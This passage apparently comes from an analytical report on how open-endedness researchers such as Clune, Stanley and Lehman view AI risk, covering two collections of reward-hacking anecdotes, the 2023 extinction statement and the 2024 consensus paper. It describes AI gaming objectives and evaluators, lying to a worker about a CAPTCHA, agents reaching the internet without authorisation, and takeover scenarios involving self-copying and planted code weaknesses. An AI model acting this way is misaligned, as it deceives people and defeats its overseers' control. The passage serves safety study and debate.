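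Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman admitted that they had "few confident recommendations". They wanted researchers to study control in systems too weak to do much harm, before any open-ended search could produce general AI. All their remedies were steps for researchers to take, and they didn't suggest slowing down or involving governments.

### The sequel

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the 2018 collection from evolution to the rest of AI. Lehman and Clune are co-authors, along with Ryan Sullivan and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind. Clune and Cong Lu now also list Recursive, which Clune co-founded, as an affiliation, though they did most of the work elsewhere.

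Sixteen of the paper's 26 anecdotes are new, and the other ten come from interviews, publications and posts online. The authors asked for stories on social media and approached some researchers directly, including people who had told them a good one over drinks at a conference. In their call for submissions, they wrote that the stories matter "as society grapples with the question of AI Safety and Existential Risk", and that regulators can't cite gossip. They add that the response to the first collection was part of the reason for a second. The 2018 collection had one paragraph for AI safety researchers, but they had since cited it and put it on course reading lists, so they were now a main audience.

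Dharna and colleagues mostly left out staged tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone. The exception is a well-known case in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA. News reports made it sound as though the model had planned everything. Dharna and colleagues explain that a researcher suggested hiring someone and carried out the steps, and that the model came up with only the lie it told the worker.

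They explain more precisely than the 2018 paper how specification gaming arises, though they usually call it reward hacking. Sometimes the scoring rule is wrong. In a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, an agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

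In other cases the rule is reasonable but the designers have left out a constraint. Researchers trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold the plasma in a fusion reactor in Switzerland. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible, but it used coils meant for another purpose and put great mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team never to use it again. Nobody had written down a rule against it because any engineer would have known not to do it.

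Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon by rewarding it for novelty. The program stored the screens the agent had seen and rewarded it whenever it reached one that was different enough. The agent left the first room, went outdoors and stopped at a spot in the starting town with rippling water, moving flowers and people walking about, because the changing picture kept earning it rewards. Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for what counted as new. The example matters for open-endedness research because novelty search also depends on a measure of newness. Giving up the goal doesn't end specification gaming, since an agent can game that measure too.

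### Do foundation models make it worse?

Foundation models are large models, such as language models, that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Dharna and colleagues argue that these models still exploit loopholes, even though one might expect them to understand what people mean after learning from so much human writing. They also argue that the models' abilities can "supercharge" the old failures.

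Their best evidence comes from NetHack, a dungeon game. Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgments of progress to reward an agent, then gave it the task of reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, which nobody had managed before, but did so without leaving the first level. It ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster look like a different one at each step, and waited until something next to it looked like the Oracle. The program that checked the task counted this as success. Earlier agents had never found this trick, and the researchers suspect that the language model's guidance let theirs explore more deeply.

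In a Minecraft experiment, by contrast, knowledge learned from humans seems to have prevented a failure. OpenAI trained an agent on videos of people playing and then rewarded it for making tools. The agent found a glitch that displayed an item without making it, so it got the reward but couldn't go on to make anything better. Another version, whose training had concentrated on the opening minutes of human games, didn't get stuck on the glitch. The researchers think it had learned more about how people make basic tools.

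The remaining evidence is uneven. In one case, an evolutionary search for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers also fooled the model scoring them. In another, Claude 3 Opus remarked that a sentence about pizza toppings looked like part of a test, which is interesting but didn't exploit anything. None of the six stories in this part of the paper measures how often a system games its objective with and without a foundation model, and none involves a model newer than 2024. The stories support the abstract's claim that foundation models "can" supercharge failures, but not the stronger claim in the paper's summary of the evidence, which drops the "can".

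### What changed between the two collections

| | Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | Dharna and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Persuade biologists that digital evolution is creative, and save the stories from being lost | Inform researchers, the public and regulators about AI that escapes its makers' intentions |
| Tone | Amused throughout | Often amused, then grave at the end |
| Safety content | One paragraph in the discussion | A stated aim, and most of the closing discussion |
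| Remedies | Improve the objective and run it again | Automated defences, independent oversight, regulation and a public say in AI's values |

Some of the darker tone comes from what the authors asked for. In 2018 they asked for surprising behaviour, and in the later call they asked for it "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". That change could have made the two collections this different even if AI had stayed the same.

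Neither collection can show how common the behaviour is, although both papers conclude that it is common. Researchers don't send in stories about experiments that went as planned, and nobody counted those. An anecdote can still prove that something is possible, and the falling tower alone shows that a sensible-looking score may reward the wrong thing. The 2018 collection includes a six-legged robot that had to walk without its feet touching the ground, and did so by flipping over and walking on its elbows. In 2024 a different algorithm found a similar solution for a humanoid robot, which slid along on its hips. This repetition suggests that the trouble lies in how people set the task and not in one kind of algorithm.

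The papers' claims about fixing unwanted behaviour have also changed. Several of the 2018 stories describe a program that fixed faulty software by evolving it and sometimes passed its tests by cheating. Lehman and colleagues reported that better scoring or a ban on certain behaviour "eventually outwitted evolution's creative mischief" every time. Dharna and colleagues hold that retraining a model after each new exploit cannot reliably protect against the next one.

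One of the studies they cite for this is Ofria's experiment, in which organisms stopped replicating during the test. Their 2026 account leaves out that Ofria then found a repair that worked. Their conclusion may still be right. Ofria could start again as often as he liked and knew which behaviour he was looking for, whereas a company may discover what its model is doing only after millions of people are using it. But that argument is about releasing AI to the public, and Ofria's experiment doesn't establish it.

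The papers also describe different dangers. In the 2018 stories about cheating, the creatures mostly exploit a formula or a bug. In the 2026 paper, the main concern is AI that exploits whoever is judging it. In one experiment, people watched a robot hand on a screen and chose the clips in which it seemed to be doing better, and it learned to look as though it was holding an object when it wasn't. In another, a language model that wrote programming puzzles misled the model labelling them. Training with human or AI feedback is the standard way to align a language model, and the 2026 paper concludes that this training shifts what the AI exploits from the task to the evaluator.

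They expect an arms race between alignment methods and AI that gets round them. They want automated defences that keep adapting, because people can't inspect everything that AI systems do. They also ask who will oversee those defences, since an automated defence has its own objective that could be gamed, but they have no answer.

They also call for independent oversight and for researchers to work with policymakers, citing the 2024 paper in *Science* on extreme AI risks that Clune co-wrote. They want the public to help decide which values AI should follow, perhaps by voting. They warn against handing full control to automated systems that nobody can deploy safely, but they don't call for AI development to slow down, and they give no probability or date for a disaster. They refer only to "the worst fears regarding AI safety and misalignment", which they contrast with the prospect of AI that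 advances every science.

In the final pages, Dharna and colleagues return to the problem from 2020. They doubt that better objectives will be enough, and suggest that holding AI strictly to any fixed objective may prevent the discoveries people want from it. They would like systems that can "transcend our expectations without escaping our intentions". Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman wanted much the same six years earlier, and the new paper is no closer to explaining how to build such systems.

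## The 2023 extinction statement and the 2024 paper on extreme AI risks

Until 2023, Clune, Lehman and Ecoffet addressed their warnings about open-ended AI to other researchers. In May of that year, Clune and Ecoffet signed the extinction statement, which was addressed to the public, and in October Clune co-wrote a paper recommending how companies and governments should respond. If the researchers moved from adding caveats to raising alarm, these two documents should show it.

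### A statement of one sentence

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, better known as the extinction statement. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, head the list of signatories, which also includes the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

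The Center for AI Safety kept the text short on purpose. It thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and it wanted to open up that discussion. It also wanted to create common knowledge, so that worried experts would learn how many others were worried and know that those others had learned it too. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center verified signatories by email or personal contact, so a listed name is good evidence that the person agreed to sign.

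Signing the 2023 extinction statement is weak evidence of what a person believes about the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both think it deserves as much attention as nuclear war. The statement also doesn't commit signatories to any action, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve a larger training run.

Clune's 2019 asteroid argument was already close to the position of the 2023 extinction statement. Someone who held his view could have signed the statement without changing their estimate of the danger. The statement does go further, by naming human extinction and calling for the risk to be treated as a global priority, whereas Clune had asked for discussion and safety research.

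### Who signed

Besides Clune and Ecoffet, Jakob Foerster of Oxford signed the statement. So did several people from exploration research, a neighbouring field concerned with getting AI agents to seek out unfamiliar situations. Yuri Burda and Harrison Edwards of OpenAI had developed a method that rewards an agent for seeing things that one of its neural networks can't yet predict. Max Jaderberg had worked at DeepMind on agents that train in a vast range of automatically generated games. Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind had worked on rewarding agents for reaching rarely visited states, and a year later he co-wrote, with Edward Hughes and others, the paper that defines open-endedness by novelty and learnability.

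These signatures show that some people who build exploring agents took the risk of extinction from AI seriously. They may not have been worried about exploring agents in particular, since hundreds of scientists from other branches of AI signed the same statement.

The Center's web page shows only some of the signatories until a visitor asks for more. Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Tim Rocktäschel were not among the names shown in October 2024, but they may still have signed. Even if none of them did, that would reveal little about their views. Lehman, for example, had co-written a 2020 paper about keeping open-ended AI under control, so a missing signature would not mean he thought the subject unimportant.

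People who disagree with a statement usually leave better evidence than a missing signature. According to the press release, no leaders from Meta had signed the 2023 statement. One of those leaders, Yann LeCun, had argued in print four years earlier that AI would have no urge to dominate people. Readers know he disagreed because he said so and gave his reasons, and his missing signature adds almost nothing to that.

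### The charge of distraction

The main criticism of the extinction statement was that it drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this argument to the BBC and said existing AI was nowhere near capable enough for such risks to materialise. A program that wrongly accuses people of welfare fraud can ruin lives without being intelligent, and the officials who should be regulating it have limited time.

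Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had already replied in the press release. He listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that society was grappling with, and said that industry and governments also needed to confront the chance that future AI could threaten human existence. He added that the public hadn't been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it wasn't too early to prepare for AI.

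Narayanan was right about the AI of 2023, but the statement concerns later systems, so that part of his criticism doesn't apply to it. His point about distraction is harder to answer. Hendrycks said that both kinds of risk deserve attention, which doesn't show that both will get it. The comparison with pandemics is also weaker than it sounds, because epidemiologists had centuries of outbreaks to learn from, and no such record exists for superhuman AI.

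Clune and his co-authors gave a better reply that October, writing that present and future risks often have similar causes and remedies, so work on one helps with the other. This is true of some remedies. Whistleblower protections could expose both a biased hiring program and a model that had escaped its developer's control. But protecting a model from foreign spies doesn't help someone the hiring program rejected, so governments still have to choose how to divide their effort.

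Another reason for suspicion is that some of the signatories ran the companies building the technology. Hendrycks called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before anyone had made an atomic bomb, and many of those scientists went on to make one. His comparison shows that people can sincerely fear a technology and build it anyway, which matters for interpreting Clune's signature as much as those of the chief executives.

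### From rapid progress to loss of control

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) contains the argument that the extinction statement left out. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023) describes it as a consensus paper and dates it to 24 October 2023. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024 as "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". Clune is an author of both versions. His co-authors include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and several AI scientists from China. At least 15 of the group, including Clune, had signed the extinction statement.

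The paper began with the speed of AI progress. In 2019, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten. Four years later, AI systems could write software and generate photorealistic scenes on demand. The paper said this progress was likely to continue, because technology companies had the cash to make their training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger and AI was beginning to help with the programming and data collection for new AI. It argued that there was no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level, and that people must take seriously the possibility of AI outperforming humans in many critical areas "within this decade or the next".

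Companies were also trying to make AI autonomous, meaning able to plan, act in the world and pursue goals. An autonomous system might pursue a harmful goal because a criminal gave it one, or because its makers did so by mistake, since nobody knows how to align AI reliably with complex values. It could then win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, and copy itself to servers around the world so that people couldn't stop it. AI was already writing a large share of new code, and a future system could plant weaknesses in that code and later use them to take over computers that run banks, armies and governments.

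Bengio and colleagues also describe how people could lose control gradually, even if AI doesn't plot to take it. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, organisations that pay people to check its decisions may lose out to those that don't. Companies, governments and armies could therefore hand over one important role after another to AI. Bengio and colleagues say that losing control either way could be irreversible and could end in the "marginalization or even extinction of humanity".

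"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" gives no probability for any of these steps. In its escape scenario, the AI must be skilful enough to defeat the people trying to stop it. The paper's example of software that people struggle to control, the computer worm, only partly supports this scenario, because a worm is small and can run on ordinary machines, whereas a leading AI model needs expensive hardware whose owner could switch it off.

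Part of the scenario has since happened on a small scale. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation, and that the company later paused training of its most capable models. So AI agents can get past the limits their makers set, though in this case people could still respond.

The quieter scenario needs fewer assumptions, only that AI is useful and that its users compete. It may also be harder to prevent, because each decision to drop a human check can make sense to the organisation making it, and no single decision looks like the moment humanity lost control.

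### What companies and governments should do

Bengio and colleagues call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They describe this as comparable to spending on AI capabilities, although a company that spent exactly a third would have twice as much left for other AI research. In the 2024 version, they estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. The share of publications is a crude measure of spending, but it gives an idea of how large a change they wanted.

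Companies could meet the target on paper without changing much, because the authors don't say what counts as safety spending. Training a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, and it also makes it a better product. The research topics they list are a better guide to what they want:

- supervising AI that can produce false but convincing work
- keeping AI reliable in situations it hasn't met before
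- understanding the inner workings of large models
- detecting dangerous abilities earlier
- preparing for failures that so far exist only in theory, such as AI that learns to feign obedience

The recommendations for governments in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" are more specific. Regulators would protect whistleblowers, monitor the use of supercomputers, and require companies to register their models and report incidents. Before a company releases an advanced system, regulators would be able to test whether it can copy itself, break into computers or help people make pandemic pathogens. Developers would be legally accountable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

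Bengio and colleagues wanted rules to focus on the few most powerful systems and to spare academic research and small, predictable models from unnecessary bureaucracy. Such rules would not have burdened POET, Clune's obstacle-course program.

The 2024 paper's strictest measures are for AI that did not yet exist, "such as models that could circumvent human control". Governments would have to be prepared to license the development of such models, pause it if the models show worrying capabilities, control access to them, and require security that can keep out hackers working for other states. These restrictions would last until adequate protections were ready.

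"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" calls for governments to be able to stop development, but it doesn't call for an immediate stop. It leaves its two most important terms undefined, because it doesn't specify which capabilities are worrying enough to justify a pause or what protection would be adequate to end one. For the period before the laws are ready, it asks companies to make "if-then" commitments, which name the dangerous abilities a company will look for and the safety measures it will take if it finds them. It says these commitments should be detailed and scrutinised by outsiders.

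### From October 2023 to May 2024

The version in *Science* makes the same argument as the first one but has tougher demands and a twenty-fifth author, the Berkeley computer scientist Trevor Darrell. Its first reference is to the extinction statement, and it notes that researchers had warned of extreme risks without agreeing on how to manage them. By then Britain had held an international summit on AI safety, the US president had issued an executive order, and the EU had agreed on its AI Act. Bengio and colleagues considered these first steps promising but far too small.

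The most important addition is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft systems and medical devices already have to prepare such arguments. The October version relied mainly on regulators to find dangerous abilities. The May version puts the burden of proof on the developers of the most advanced AI, partly because tests can easily miss a problem and partly because governments might not acquire the necessary expertise in time.

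They also proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of ability and relax if progress slows. This would allow politicians who disagree about the pace of AI to agree on a law, since those who expect slow progress would also expect the strict rules never to apply. But the rules depend on measuring AI's abilities, which is difficult. An ability that nobody has noticed can't trigger a rule, and the group warned in October that developers discover some abilities only well after release.

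The passage on stopping also became stronger. The October version said governments must be prepared to "pause development". The May version said they must be prepared to halt both development and deployment, and to limit how much autonomy AI has in key roles in society. Both versions applied this only to exceptionally capable future systems, and neither defined a worrying capability.

### What was new since 2019

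Clune had already raised several of the consensus paper's worries in his 2019 safety section. He wrote that people might not be able to control an AI's values or understand how it works, and that organisations might adopt a dangerous method because it was faster. He also called for safety research.

In 2019 Clune presented mainstream, hand-built AI as the safer route and saw no risk of a sudden jump from it. By 2023 he was warning that this route could also lead to extinction. The 2024 consensus paper is about the large models that mainstream developers were building, and it warns that "unforeseen abilities and behaviors emerge spontaneously" as developers scale them up.

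The consensus paper never discusses AI-generating algorithms, and its remedies don't fit them particularly well. Officials watching for larger training runs could miss the sudden jump that Clune imagined, because it would need no extra computing power. They would have a better chance of catching it if the experiment already used a supercomputer, but they would still need to recognise what the experiment was doing in time.

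The timing is more urgent in the 2024 paper than in Clune's 2019 paper, though the two refer to different events. In 2019, Clune wrote that a sudden jump was unlikely to happen soon. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" takes seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many areas by the end of the 2030s. It gives no odds, so it can't be used to calculate how far Clune's own forecast had moved.

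The biggest difference is in what Clune asked for. In 2019 he appealed only to fellow researchers and set no condition for stopping. Four years later he endorsed spending targets, legal liability, licensing and government powers to halt development.

The safety case is hard to reconcile with how he had justified his own research programme. He had said he believed its benefits outweighed its risks but had not explained why, which would not be enough for a developer under the 2024 proposal. The comparison is a little unfair, since he was describing a research agenda and the proposal covers only the most advanced systems, but it would be fairer if the agenda succeeded in producing such systems.

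### One author among twenty-five

Clune took responsibility for the whole consensus paper, including the passages on extinction and halting development. He did so for two versions, seven months apart, and the second was stricter, so it is reasonable to hold him to what the paper says.

But Clune may have been more worried than the paper suggests, because a text that 25 people from several countries and disciplines must accept tends to leave out whatever any of them strongly opposed. He may also have accepted demands that he would not have made alone. The paper gives no probability of catastrophe to attribute to him, and it doesn't say whether he and his co-authors should work on more capable AI themselves.

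Jeff Clune, Dawn Song and David Krueger all agreed in the 2024 paper that governments must be able to halt AI development, but this didn't settle what each of them should do in the meantime. Clune co-founded Recursive in January 2026. Song became a vice-president for AI research at Meta. In July she signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which employees of leading AI companies ask for the means to slow AI down. But in a comment copied by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, she called deliberate slowing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary. Krueger, a computer scientist in Montreal, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November, which condemns Anthropic for racing to build AI that improves itself.

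### Other public statements, 2023 to 2026

Two well-known appeals asked for much more than the extinction statement did. One was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk were among those who signed. According to the institute's *Statement* (2026), nobody heeded the letter.

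The second appeal came out on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 signatories, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety later put the number at over 50,000. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The ban would apply to every developer, whereas the consensus paper would let developers of the most advanced AI proceed if they could show that the risks were acceptable.

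Signing either appeal would reveal more about a researcher's views than signing the extinction statement, because many people who worry about AI risk reject what each appeal calls for. The table covers the other four documents.

| Document | What its signatories or authors endorsed | Open-endedness and exploration researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Clune, Ecoffet, Foerster, Burda, Edwards, Jaderberg, Schaul |
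| Consensus paper, October 2023 and May 2024 | A third of AI research budgets for safety, and governments able to halt development | Clune, as co-author |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | An international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI development | Ecoffet, Huizinga, Hughes, Schaul |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, November 2026 | Anthropic is not a safe AI company | None at its launch |

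The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* warn that automated AI research could speed up progress faster than people can understand or control the results. They say that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down. Like the consensus paper, the statement calls for the ability to slow down but doesn't say that it is time to do so.

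In 2020, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman proposed only steps for researchers to take. By 2026, Ecoffet had signed an appeal for a government to act. Joost Huizinga, who had worked with him on the exploration algorithm Go-Explore, also signed it. So did Edward Hughes, now chief scientist of the company Inherent, who commented that slower progress towards automated research would give people time to understand how AI changes society. Hughes had led the 2024 paper on defining open-endedness, so his signature is evidence that some people at the centre of the field are concerned about the pace of AI.

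Clune, Rocktäschel, Foerster, Stanley and Lehman aren't among the names that akrolsmir copied on 28 July. Their absence proves very little, because 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous at that point, more people signed afterwards, and only employees of frontier AI companies could sign, which would exclude someone who worked solely at a university.

Their absence from *The MisAnthropic Statement* is no more revealing. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public. A researcher who fears self-improving AI might still trust Anthropic more than its rivals, and a founder of another AI company might hesitate to attack a competitor. Signing isn't clear evidence of fear either, since the signatories include leaders of campaigns to pause AI as well as Guillaume Verdon,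 who is known for arguing that AI should advance faster. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) is clearer about what the institute's leaders want. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, urges Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and push for laws that would make its competitors stop too.

The closest successor to the consensus paper appeared on 28 September 2026. Hinton, Bengio and Song wrote it with more than a dozen others, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan reports that they warned that AI able to automate AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, and again named human extinction as the worst outcome of losing control. They cited figures showing that the share of research and development that AI did under only light human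 supervision had risen from 1% to 26% between March and August. AI's help in building new AI, which in 2023 had been one reason among several to expect rapid progress, was now the main danger, and it was also what Clune and his co-founders had set up Recursive to develop.

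## Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, the authors of novelty search

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman have a less complete record on catastrophic risk than Jeff Clune. In January 2025 Stanley said that fear of what AI might do was one reason he had left AI research. Less than five months later he held a senior post at a company trying to build superintelligence. Lehman has written about AI safety since at least 2019 but has said little in his own name about catastrophe.

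### The hopes of 2017

In their 2017 essay with Lisa Soros, Stanley and Lehman called open-endedness a grand challenge whose solution could "radically alter our civilization". They imagined algorithms that would keep inventing buildings, medicines, music and mathematical proofs. They also wrote that science might distil open-endedness into an algorithm that could produce an AI that surpassed its makers, and that this AI could start its own open-ended processes.

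In their one paragraph on safety, Stanley and colleagues hoped that good values might be easier to evolve than to define, since open-ended evolution had produced human values. But it also produced the human capacity for war, and wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive. Two years later, Clune drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same history.

Elsewhere in the essay, the three objected that AI researchers usually define intelligence as solving problems, which leaves out creativity. They wrote that a general open-ended system would instead be "a creative master that wanders the space of the imagination". This was a reason for excitement in 2017, but by 2025 Stanley thought it was also a reason to worry.

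### Why Stanley stopped

Stanley led the open-endedness team at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022 and then co-founded Maven, a social network that encourages chance encounters instead of rewarding popularity. On 6 January 2025 the podcast Doom Debates released *Debate with a former OpenAI Research Team Lead*, a 157-minute debate with Stanley. The host, Liron Shapira, volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI and asks his guests for their "P(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe.

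Stanley wouldn't put a number on the risk, but he said the probability was above zero and that his sense of it changed from day to day. He took human extinction seriously, and this was a big reason he had stopped doing machine-learning research, because he hadn't been sure he could be proud of the work. Giving up AI's benefits, which might include a great reduction in suffering, also troubled him, and he found the losses on either side "totally unacceptable".

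His departure is good evidence that he was afraid. It also suggests he changed his mind, since he describes growing uneasy about work he had once been content to do. But he gave this account more than two years after leaving OpenAI, and he didn't say when the unease began.

Another reason he refused to give a number was that he thought both sides of the argument about doom were picturing the wrong kind of machine, and he wanted to talk about that.

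### The argument that superintelligence will be open-ended

Stanley's case runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence must be creative, because endless invention is the most distinctive thing about human intelligence.
2. Creativity on a large scale is divergent. Evolution and civilisation, the two great examples, keep branching out and have no destination.
3. Intelligence can't remove the need to explore. A superintelligence would form better hypotheses than people do, but it would still have to test them, and it would know that distant goals are a poor guide.
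4. A superintelligence will therefore follow its interests instead of organising itself around a goal, and safety work that assumes a powerful optimiser, a system that pushes the world towards one fixed target, will miss the danger.

He called open-endedness "a different kind of danger" and said he wanted people to grapple with it.

The third step took up much of the debate. Stanley thinks that someone who set out to build a computer in 1844, a century before the electronic computer ENIAC, would have failed. ENIAC depended on vacuum tubes, and he thinks nobody aiming at a computer would have thought of doing the research that led to them. Shapira answered that the people of 1844 weren't intelligent enough, and that a superintelligence could have gone straight to a modern computer.

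The history of computing partly supports each of them. Charles Babbage had already designed a programmable mechanical computer by 1844, so a person aiming directly at a computer could get surprisingly far with the logic. But nobody had yet discovered the electron, and it is hard to see how thought alone could have replaced the experiments needed to find it. Stanley seems right that even a superintelligence would need to experiment, though it might need far fewer trials than people did.

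The fourth step doesn't follow from the others. Civilisation as a whole has no destination, but it consists of people with goals, and many of its stepping stones came from engineers who badly wanted to fix a particular problem. A superintelligence could likewise be creative over the long run while ruthlessly pursuing short-term goals.

Stanley accepts that objectives work when they are modest, meaning that the necessary stepping stones are already in place. Taking power from people might be modest in this sense, because it would require money, persuasion and the ability to break into computers, all of which already exist. So even if he is right about the limits of long-range planning, the danger from optimisers remains.

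Shapira asked whether an AI could be creative and also much better than people at reaching goals. Stanley didn't think so, and suggested that people might already be near the limit. But he agreed that some possible intelligence could dominate people as people dominate monkeys. He would attribute that to its greater creativity, though the cause would make little difference to the people it dominated.

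### Many interests instead of one goal

Much of the fear of superintelligence is based on instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Whether its goal is to cure a disease or win at chess, an AI would do better with more computers and couldn't succeed once someone turned it off.

Stanley doubts that this applies to superintelligence. Shapira suggested to him that an AI interested in going to Pluto might enslave humanity to get there. Stanley replied that it would have many other interests, and that extreme action in pursuit of one would stop it from pursuing the rest. For example, an AI that also cared about music and human history would lose much of what interested it if it wrecked civilisation to build rockets.

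That is a reasonable answer to the story of an AI that turns the planet into paperclips. It is much weaker against instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any purpose. Electricity, computers and continued existence would help the AI with Pluto, music and history alike, so having more interests would give it more reasons to want them. How much an AI would lose by taking extreme action also depends on its power, and a system far more capable than people might be able to push them aside and lose little. An interest in people would not necessarily protect them either, since biologists find mice interesting and still experiment on them.

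Evolution, Stanley's favourite example, is also awkward for him here. He describes survival and reproduction as a constraint on every lineage, not an objective, because the first cell could already do both. But that constraint alone was enough to produce organisms that compete for food and resist being eaten, because lineages that failed to persist disappeared. An open-ended system that kept whichever versions of itself were best at getting copied could end up behaving similarly, even if nobody had given it a goal.

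### Asking permission

Stanley had no firm views on policy. He suggested studying how institutions have kept open-ended processes under control, and he tentatively proposed that an AI's largest decisions should require human approval, probably forever. Under this proposal, a superintelligence would need permission to spend half of the available resources on a gigantic particle accelerator.

A rule like this suits an open-ended system better than one might expect, because such systems already need constraints. The 2017 essay describes a proposal by Soros and Stanley in which a simulated creature must meet a minimum standard before it can reproduce. In Lux Capital's *The future of science in an age of spending cuts*, a podcast conversation from spring 2025, Stanley applied the same idea to research organisations. An AI laboratory can let its staff explore freely and still rule out finger painting.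 In principle, then, people could forbid certain steps without directing the system towards a particular goal.

It is hard to know which steps to forbid. A giant accelerator is easy to notice, but on Stanley's theory the discoveries that matter most usually look minor at first. A committee that reviewed only the largest decisions would have had no reason to look at the vacuum tube. If it also reviewed small decisions, it would run into the conflict between control and creativity that Lehman and his co-authors described in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. The rule also helps only if the AI accepts a refusal, and a system protecting its many interests might not accept one.

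The idea that open-endedness is a separate danger doesn't depend on Stanley's forecast about goals. A month after the debate came out, Sheth and colleagues argued that open-ended systems need oversight and safety tests that adapt as the systems change, and they addressed their recommendations to companies, academics, governments and funders. *Position* (2026), which argues that safety must come before anyone deploys open-ended agents, describes "a distinct and underexplored class of safety challenges", including the loss of predictability and of effective control. An open-ended system could cause these problems whether it had one goal, many interests or neither. The claim that existing safety methods may not fit open-ended systems is narrower, and much easier to defend, than the claim that a superintelligence won't pursue goals.

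### Stanley's return

By 29 May 2025, Stanley was senior vice president of open-endedness at Lila Sciences (Tech Brew, 2025), in charge of making the company's AI open-ended. Lila wants to build "scientific superintelligence", its term for AI that greatly exceeds human ability across the sciences and runs experiments by itself in automated laboratories. In January, Stanley had said that superintelligence would be open-ended and that this made it dangerous in a way few people had considered.

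According to Lila Sciences' 2026 profile of Stanley's team, the company's chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, persuaded him to join with two offers. Stanley could assemble a basic research team with the money and time to make major advances, and the team would work beside scientists and robots in physical laboratories. Stanley adds that open-endedness is one bet among many at most AI companies but "mission critical" at Lila. The profile doesn't mention his earlier doubts, which is unsurprising because the company published it on its own website.

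He had more freedom in the conversation that Lux Capital published, but he didn't raise the subject there either. He complained that the leading AI companies had all converged on language models and were chasing test scores that would eventually mislead them. He urged them to set up protected teams for unconventional research, and the only drawback he saw was that these teams might help large companies concentrate resources. In January he had wanted people to think about the dangers of open-endedness, but by spring he was encouraging companies to invest in it as an area that could disrupt the whole industry.

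These positions are compatible. He may think that a company working on materials and medicines is a safer place for the research than a general AI laboratory, or that someone who worries about open-endedness should be the one building it. He may also have found the offer too attractive to turn down. None of these possibilities would explain how he decided whether he could be proud of the work.

Lila resembles Stanley's proposal in one respect. If a superintelligence has to run experiments to make progress, whoever controls the laboratory can hold it back, and according to the 2026 profile, people will still set priorities and allocate resources. His colleague David D'Ambrosio adds that the process will need people for "sanity-checking". But the profile presents this as a way of doing good science and doesn't connect it with safety. Lila also gives its AI considerable discretion over the smaller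 steps. In the Tech Brew report, Andrew Beam of Lila says that the model decides what to do with the result of an experiment and then asks the next questions. By Stanley's reasoning, the consequences of those choices are the hardest to foresee.

In September 2026 the team was planning a white paper on four research areas, none of which was safety: generating ideas, judging how interesting they are, studying how models represent them internally, and automating the whole cycle of hypothesis and experiment.

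### Correct answers from a tangled network

The work on internal representation began with a 2025 paper by Stanley, Akarsh Kumar, Clune and Lehman. It could matter for safety, although Stanley promotes it on other grounds. He explained it in episode 316 of *The Jim Rutt Show*.

The experiment used Picbreeder, the website where visitors breed pictures, which had given Stanley the idea for novelty search. A small neural network draws each picture. One visitor had bred a skull, and when Stanley's group changed the strength of a single connection in its network, the skull's mouth opened or closed. They then trained a larger network in the conventional way, by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors, until it drew almost exactly the same skull. Changing one connection in this network might dent a cheek or make an eye vanish. Only the first network had an internal structure that matched the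 parts of a skull.

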